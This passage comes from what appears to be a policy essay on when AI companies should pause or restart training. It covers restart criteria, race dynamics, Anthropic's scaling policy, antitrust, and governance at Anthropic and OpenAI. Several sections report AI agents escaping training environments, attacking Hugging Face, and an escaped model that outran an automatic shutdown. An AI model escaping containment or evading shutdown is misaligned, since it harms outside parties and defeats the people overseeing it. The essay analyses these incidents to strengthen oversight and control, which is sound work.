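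The essay is more specific about the safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they improve. Monitorability is a sensible place to start because much of the other evidence for a restart depends on it. If staff can't tell when a model is breaking a rule, a diagnostic run that finds no violations proves very little.

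### A rule for restarting

A company should write its restart conditions when it stops training, while it still remembers why it stopped and before the losses from waiting build up. For each condition, it should also decide what evidence it will accept and what would make it stop again. The table gives an example, with illustrative numbers, for a company whose model has escaped its training environment.

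| Condition | Evidence before restarting | Halt again if |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | People and AI agents attack the environment by many different methods for a set number of hours; a second team checks the repairs | An agent makes any outside connection |
| Monitors catch escapes | Staff stage 300 varied escapes, and the monitors rate every one as serious | Monitors miss or underrate a real escape |
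| Staff can stop any run within 10 minutes | Unannounced drills, including some with the automatic shutdown disabled | A real stop or a drill takes longer |
| The model respects its limits | Diagnostic runs of increasing size, with some impossible tasks | Attempts to get around the limits become more common as the run grows |

As with 300 failed attacks on a filter, catching all 300 staged escapes would put the failure rate below about 1%, provided that the escapes truly differ from one another. The company could run some of these tests routinely, so that it doesn't find out in an emergency that its shutdown system has failed. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists one tool for this purpose, Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November to track and stop AI workloads.

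A named person should then sign off on the restart and record how the evidence meets each condition. After the July incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Naming one person prevents a common failure in which the security team approves the network, the research team approves the model, and nobody checks whether the two are safe together. That person must be free to refuse, and their bonus or promotion should not depend on the run's success.

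A restart is hard to refuse when the conditions for it are vague. Carroll wrote in September that the halt would last until OpenAI had "hardened our systems further", which almost any improvement would satisfy. The two conditions in the company's incident report were better, but they did not mention the failed shutdown. OpenAI still repaired the shutdown mechanism before restarting, but a written condition would have required it to show that the repair worked.

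A deadline can gradually replace evidence as the reason to restart. Staff need a target date for planning, and a halt with no review date may continue out of habit. But when the date arrives, managers may ask whether anyone has a strong reason to wait longer, which puts the burden of proof back on the people who are worried. A company can avoid this by using the date to review the evidence and automatically extending the halt if any condition for restarting is unmet.

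OpenAI's most common failure has been to repair only what the last incident exposed. In July, the security team rebuilt a damaged service, and agents quickly got out again. The August improvements were much broader, but they left open a gap that an agent used in September. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked in Exame whether OpenAI would put a bandage on the problem and resume as soon as possible, or find the root cause and fix it. The red-teaming before the October restart was much more than a quick fix, because it looked for escape routes that no agent had yet used in training. It may have done less to address why agents try to escape, such as impossible tasks and rewards for getting an answer by any means.

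A company may learn during a halt that one of its conditions for restarting was wrong or impossible to meet. It should be able to change the condition, but the person who wants to restart should not do so alone. The company should record the original wording, the new wording and the reason for the change, so that a later reader can tell whether the safeguards improved or the company lowered its standard.

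## When competitors do not stop

If the company in the opening example has rivals, a halt affects who leads the field as well as how safe its own model is. Suppose it stops for six months and a less careful developer overtakes it. Customers and researchers move to the rival, and the most capable model now has weaker safeguards. The careful company has less money for safety research and less influence over other developers. The total risk could be higher than if it had never stopped.

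Anthropic makes this argument in its current Responsible Scaling Policy. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to plan for.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The argument is based on a company's marginal risk, the danger its model adds to that from other developers' models, rather than its absolute risk.

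Suppose five companies sell models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and together the models create a 5% chance that someone does. If one company withdraws its model, an attacker can use one of the other four, so the chance stays close to 5%. Each company's marginal risk is almost zero, and each can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would achieve little, even though the 5% risk would disappear if all five withdrew.

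Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. A filter that blocks information every rival gives out freely hinders biologists without protecting anyone. But this reasoning works much better for misuse than for harm by the model itself. An attacker needs only one model, so a second adds little risk. If two companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 2%, and the risk from one company does not excuse the risk the other adds.

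Anthropic's policy allows marginal arguments but requires the company to disclose them. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when the marginal risk is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to continue, it must also report:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, and how the comparison affected its decision
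- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board must approve the report.

### The race in numbers

A simple calculation shows when halting alone backfires. All the numbers are invented. A leader's model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 4%, and only the developer in the lead can cause a catastrophe. A pause lowers the leader's risk to r′ but gives the rival a chance q of taking the lead. If R is the rival's risk, then:

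total risk = (1 − q) × r′ + q × R

| Leader's choice | Leader's risk | Rival's chance of taking the lead | Total risk if the rival carries 4% | Total risk if the rival carries 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Two months | 0.5% | 10% | 0.85% | 0.55% |
| Six months | 0.2% | 70% | 2.86% | 0.76% |

A two-month pause slightly lowers the risk when the rival is careless, but a six-month pause almost triples it. When the rival carries only a 1% risk, both pauses lower the risk, and the shorter one lowers it more.

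Pausing lowers the total risk as long as q is below (r − r′) ÷ (R − r′), where r is the leader's risk without a pause. With the careless rival, that limit is about 14% for the two-month pause and 21% for the six-month one. The leader has little room for error. If the two-month pause gave the rival a 20% chance of taking the lead instead of 10%, the total risk would rise to 1.2%.

This supports short pauses, timed for when the leader can learn most, rather than a rule against ever pausing alone. The training halts of 2026 lasted days or weeks.

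The result also depends on the assumption that only the leader is dangerous. If the rival's model instead carries its 4% risk even in second place, the two models together create a risk of 4.96% without a pause, 4.48% after a two-month pause and 4.19% after a six-month pause, so any pause lowers the total risk. Anyone who argues against pausing unilaterally therefore has to explain why taking the lead would make the rival more dangerous. It might do so if the leader has by far the most capable model or sets the standards that others copy.

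Companies also have to estimate these risks for themselves, and most of them probably think they are more careful than their rivals. If two companies each estimate their own risk at 1% and the other's at 4%, both will refuse a long pause, and at least one of them will be wrong about the risks.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, removed the company's 2023 promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The promise had always had an exception for competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its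 safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards than before and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

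Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its inconclusive tests left it with a weak case to put to anyone else.
- **Politics.** Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.
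- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND considers its own Level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this because loose definitions would have defeated the policy's purpose.

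Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, led the rewrite. He argued that the old policy was already distorting the company's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would force a pause and badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public, so they were under enormous pressure to find that the model was below the threshold. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

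Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alert others to the danger, because a company stops being able to show that its model is safe long before it can convince outsiders that the model is dangerous. If it paused in between, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thought that protecting model weights against states within about two years would have required a pause that might last years, and that Anthropic should not make that sacrifice alone. He accepted that stopping alone could be right in some future situation, but did not trust anyone to write down the conditions in advance.

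### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour determines what Anthropic must do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
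| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

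The table leaves out the situation that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. Anthropic's lead is then too small for the first promise to apply. The second promise doesn't apply either, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and a single company with weak protections is enough to rule it out.

The first promise may seldom apply either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei said in November that the leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that none of them would soon have a comparable model.

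In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in its policy that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where none of the three situations applies. Its decision in November to postpone pretraining shows that it will sometimes do so. But outsiders cannot enforce a promise to consider a pause. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would stop even if it failed to meet the weaker commitments it still makes unconditionally.

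### The critics' case

The first complaint is that Anthropic broke its word. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to temptation later. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. On this view, a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep was never a real commitment. These critics also think the footnote about competitors does not excuse the change, because employees had not presented the policy as conditional on what rivals did.

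Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. He replied that he had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that a voluntary pause had never been one of its main goals. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. The reply explains his own position better than the company's. If employees gave outsiders a stronger account than the written policy supported, the company should have corrected them while that account was still winning it trust.

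The second complaint is that Anthropic may never have the "strong evidence" about competitors that it needs before the second promise applies, because rivals keep their unfinished models and many of their protections secret. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and says it will use its best judgement. The condition is likely to go unmet, because Anthropic cannot observe whether it is met and would lose money if it were.

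Third, every developer can make the same argument. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic to Google, and all of them to China. Each may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but by continuing they together create the race that each uses to justify itself. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken their own promises without adding the new reports and published goals that Anthropic offered in exchange.

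Critics also object that Anthropic treats politics as something it cannot influence. Its chief executive advises governments and writes widely read essays, so they argue that the company helps determine what governments consider possible. If competition was forcing it to give up a protection it believed in, they say, it should have said so as loudly as it could. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only collective action can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation than it had by March 2026.

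Their overall judgement is more favourable. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that the company drop the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they accept that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report in which the company admits high risk but defends a launch will not cause the same public reaction.

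The critics are right about the damage to trust, and Anthropic is right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep provides little protection. But Anthropic had a fourth option. It could have committed to stop for, say, four weeks whenever it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, and then to publish its reasons for continuing or stopping longer. The calculation above is a much weaker reason against promising a short pause than against promising one of unlimited length. Karnofsky's concern about pressure on staff would still apply, though less strongly, because admitting to a problem would delay the company by weeks instead of years.

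### Pausing together

If the rival in the calculation also stopped, the leader could take six months, cut its risk to 0.2% and keep its lead. If the rival did not stop, the total risk would be 2.86%. The long pause is therefore safer than no pause only if the leader is at least 70% sure that the rival will stop too:

(1 − 0.7) × 2.86% + 0.7 × 0.2% ≈ 1%

In 2023 the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing as a way to provide that assurance. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they have met agreed safety conditions.

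Alaga and Schuett described four versions, each more binding than the last. Developers could take part voluntarily, under public pressure alone. They could sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. Or the law could require the tests and the pauses.

Coordinated pausing removes part of the competitive penalty for finding a danger. A company that reports a bad test result now stops alone, but under this scheme its rivals would stop too. That could also tempt a company that is behind to raise a false alarm so that everyone has to pause. A shared auditor would help with both false alarms and companies that hide bad results.

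The scheme works best if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would be better off if everyone held back, but each gains by continuing, no matter what the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry this way. Karnofsky disagrees, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. A joint pause offers nothing to a company that doesn't believe in the danger, so it will probably join only if someone forces it to.

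### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by early August.

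Frontier lab employees warned in an open letter that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that society might need an option to buy time. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes their explanation that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the missing technical and governance tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

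Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later with a third party's support, not a pause now. In a statement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company and said it expected the world would eventually need to pace AI development. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need with White House officials.

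Although the letter made only a modest request, no leading developer could plausibly claim afterward that its competitors' senior scientists saw no reason ever to slow down. But no company could learn from the letter what its competitors would do, which the leader in the calculation needs to know.

Anthropic had made a similar point in June. In a statement summarised by DigiconAsia, the company's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared the problem to arms control. They argued that a meaningful pause would need several major developers in different countries to stop together under common rules.

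### Amodei's call in September

Six weeks after the letter, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

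Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous models by studying them. They can learn much more from current models, and Amodei believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He was arguing that a pause now lowers the leader's risk by much more than it would have in 2023.

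His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can verify what it does. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

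Verification comes first because a company cannot rely on a rival's pause that it cannot observe. A company also loses little of its lead by taking this step, so it can act without waiting for anyone else.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support within a day. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would be a release hold, and the race inside the companies would continue. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

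Amodei's plan needed the help of the American and Chinese governments, but neither accepted it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This charge had some basis, since the plan combined cooperation with continued limits on AI chip exports.

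Other critics question the motives behind calls for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader most. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the accompanying rules would burden new companies most. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* questions whether voluntary restraint can last. It notes that scientists showed restraint over genetic engineering in 1975, but that commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

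A self-interested motive does not make the proposal wrong, but it does mean the leading companies should not set the terms of a slowdown alone.

### What competition law allows

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If two carmakers agreed to delay their new models until next year, customers would be worse off and both companies would face less pressure to compete. An agreement between AI companies not to train a stronger model before January has the same form, whatever its purpose.

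Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) reads the essay as a request for a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

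Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect incumbents from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

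Much of the disagreement disappears once sharing technical warnings is separated from agreeing to pause. Companies have good reason to think they may share warnings about, for example, a new jailbreak or a way that agents escaped a sandbox. A 2014 policy statement from the same two agencies found that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq cautions that the statement may not cover agreements about the pace of development, the abilities of models or the timing of releases. Kanter's assurance therefore helps with the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme more than with the joint pause, and they themselves identified antitrust law as a major obstacle.

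The agencies have also left companies with little general guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

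In the meantime, a company can decide alone to pause and publish the conditions under which it will resume, leaving its rivals free to respond. Several companies can give the same evaluators access, provided the evaluators do not pass commercial plans from one company to another. A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific, narrow arrangement through the department's existing business-review process. The government would probably need to impose or clearly authorise a binding agreement on when to train.

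### The lead over China

Even if every American developer stopped, Chinese developers might not. How much that matters depends on how far behind they are, and estimates differ. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay is an eighth to a quarter of the lead, and a six-month pause by all American developers would use up at least half of it and perhaps all. Axios also reports fears that Chinese models with published weights are closing the gap.

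thezvi believes the lead is larger, particularly if the question is how soon China could push the frontier forward by itself. Matching a model that already exists is easier than building a better one. If the leaders stood still, a follower might catch up within a year and then slow down, because it would have nobody left to imitate. Some of the catching up may also depend on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Amodei has called for a crackdown on it. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on it, an American release hold would slow them too.

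Computing power is another reason to think the lead would survive a short pause. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it considers the most important ingredient of advanced models. A pause would not transfer any chips to China, but the advantage would shrink if China built or bought more of them while American computers ran other work.

These arguments apply to a pause by the whole American industry, and much less to one company stopping alone. If Anthropic halted for three months, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China, and Anthropic's main worry would be those two companies. A company that cites China as its reason for not pausing alone should therefore explain how its own halt would change America's lead.

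Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. thezvi asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant developer. Only the first reason depends on competitors. If that reason is decisive, better verification and an agreement with China could change his position. If the other two are enough alone, Anthropic would oppose a general pause even if every competitor were willing to stop.

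## Who decides inside a company, and who checks

Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely, without specifying whose belief would count. Under the company's current policy, the views of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer matter most. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, as Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's November study.

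### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic makes its main judgements about risk through its Risk Reports, in four steps:

1. The company's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release go ahead.
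4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to elect some of its directors.

The directors and trustees receive the criticism as well as the report, so they can see objections that the executives rejected, but normally only after the decision. The policy also has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer.

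The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to continue. This extra check is sensible, because a company with dangerous rivals can almost always argue that its own model adds little risk. But the executives could instead accept a high absolute risk because they expect large benefits, and the policy would not require anyone else's approval.

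A report must have outside review if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

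These reviews are likely to come too late to change the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, then asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The public could therefore wait five weeks after the decision to learn that a reviewer disagreed with it. Anthropic hopes to hold these reviews before the board's and may later require this.

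Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it starts using a much riskier model internally between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the extra risk.

Reviewers also depend on what the company gives them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. METR had seen some of it only because of other work with the company.

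The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In July it stopped sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change weakens a useful check, because Anthropic relies partly on employees to object if the public version of a report is misleading.

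### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, so one who keeps advising against launches needs leadership's support to stay.

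The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. It can demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different course. In October 2025, OpenAI split into a for-profit company and a non-profit that oversees it, and the committee now belongs to the non-profit's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of that restructuring, the terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained allow the committee to require safeguards and halt releases. The terms also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

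The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Kolter said nobody at the company had pushed back. Outsiders don't know when the committee made these requests or why.

It is less clear whether the committee can investigate a problem by itself. Its members are part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The campaign also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes before agents attacked Hugging Face.

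In September, Kolter was also the only director of the non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, who did not sit on the company's board. The restructuring terms required a second such director within a year. The foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards in the US government, to its board and the committee. This appears to meet the requirement, because Christiano will attend meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

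OpenAI's leadership can change the framework after hearing the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic needs its board's approval for a similar change, so its rules are somewhat harder to loosen under pressure.

#### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The advisory group depends on other staff to test models and judge the results. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head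 of safety.

Both accounts agree that different senior staff are now responsible for different dangers. This can help, because assessors who work beside engineers can get problems fixed quickly, while a central team's warnings are easier to ignore. But perhaps no single team now sees how the dangers combine, for instance when a model is skilled at hacking and can also speed up its own development.

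The team's former head moved to work on recursive self-improvement, and several other safety leaders left the company around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, among them. When so many people change jobs at once, a record of who made each decision matters more. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra in August. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and that its large training run had restarted, it mentioned neither the advisory group nor the board committee.

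### Who can halt, overrule and restart

Outsiders can't easily check Google DeepMind's promise to determine whether a risk is acceptable if they don't know who has to approve a launch or who could refuse. The table therefore compares only Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate; the board committee, at least for releases; staff on call, for a single activity |
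| Who can only advise? | The experts who draft the report, staff critics and outside reviewers | The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts |
| Who can overrule the executives? | The board, through its ordinary authority over management; the Trust, by refusing approval when marginal risk plays a major role | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Who can restart? | The chief executive and the officer, with no separate procedure | The chief executive or a delegate, with no separate procedure |

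At both companies, the executives who order a halt can also end it, and no published rule requires them to get a second body's agreement first. It would be safer to let any of several people stop a run but require two independent approvals to restart it.

Suppose that two reviewers err independently, and that each would wrongly approve 20% of unsafe restarts and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones. If both had to approve a restart, only 4% of unsafe restarts would get through (0.2 × 0.2), but 19% of safe ones would be held up (1 − 0.9²). The benefit would shrink if both relied on the same report, since an error in it would mislead both.

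### Stopping within minutes

A board committee can't meet quickly enough to stop an agent that is already attacking another company. Under its August rule, OpenAI therefore leaves that decision to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause an activity if they can't clear one of the most serious alarms within 30 minutes.

The rule's main strength is that doubt leads to a stop. Not For Private Gain recounts that in June, responders linked agents' suspicious behaviour to the hacking test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". If the August rule had applied and the monitors had given the behaviour their highest rating, the responders would have had to prove that it was harmless.

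Even so, software can do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so an activity could run for an hour without anyone missing a target. The agents took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face over one weekend, or about 350 an hour if spread evenly over 48 hours. The most dangerous actions therefore need an automatic shutdown, with the 30-minute rule as a backup. In September, neither the automatic shutdown nor the 30-minute rule stopped the escaped model in time.

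OpenAI did not specify who may resume an activity after such a stop. The research team that wants the activity's results should not be able to resume it alone. Anthropic's scaling policy has no comparable rule for emergencies.

### When the people who decide gain from continuing

A halt can cost the company money and lower the value of shares that executives and staff own. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an $81 billion offering. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. OpenAI is also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public. Not For Private Gain notes that the two newest directors on both of OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

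The people who decide how long an AI company should pause are mostly those who lose money while it waits. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the company's August pause. According to Axios, she thinks pacing AI means that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios found no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would do so.

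Staff can act as a check because they often learn about a problem before the board does. At Anthropic, they can anonymously report suspected breaches of the scaling policy, and at least one of the executives who receive reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint is about the officer, a director must be among the recipients. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic gives the board quarterly updates on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar criticism of the company, to stop them raising safety concerns.

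About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether its decisions were right. An internal review in 2024 shows why that limit matters. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The missed deadline was the clearer breach of procedure, but leaving out those techniques could have made a dangerous model look safe.

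OpenAI employees can also report possible violations. They can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. But they may have become more reluctant to speak after October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

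Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if employees think talking to them is risky. A company could reduce that fear by giving staff written permission to discuss safety with named evaluators, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal connected with those discussions.

### What embedded evaluators can see

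The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes.

Before Amodei's September essay, evaluators had more limited access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. METR's autumn study of Anthropic went much deeper, but it was heavily redacted, so greater access for an evaluator does not always mean that the public learns more.

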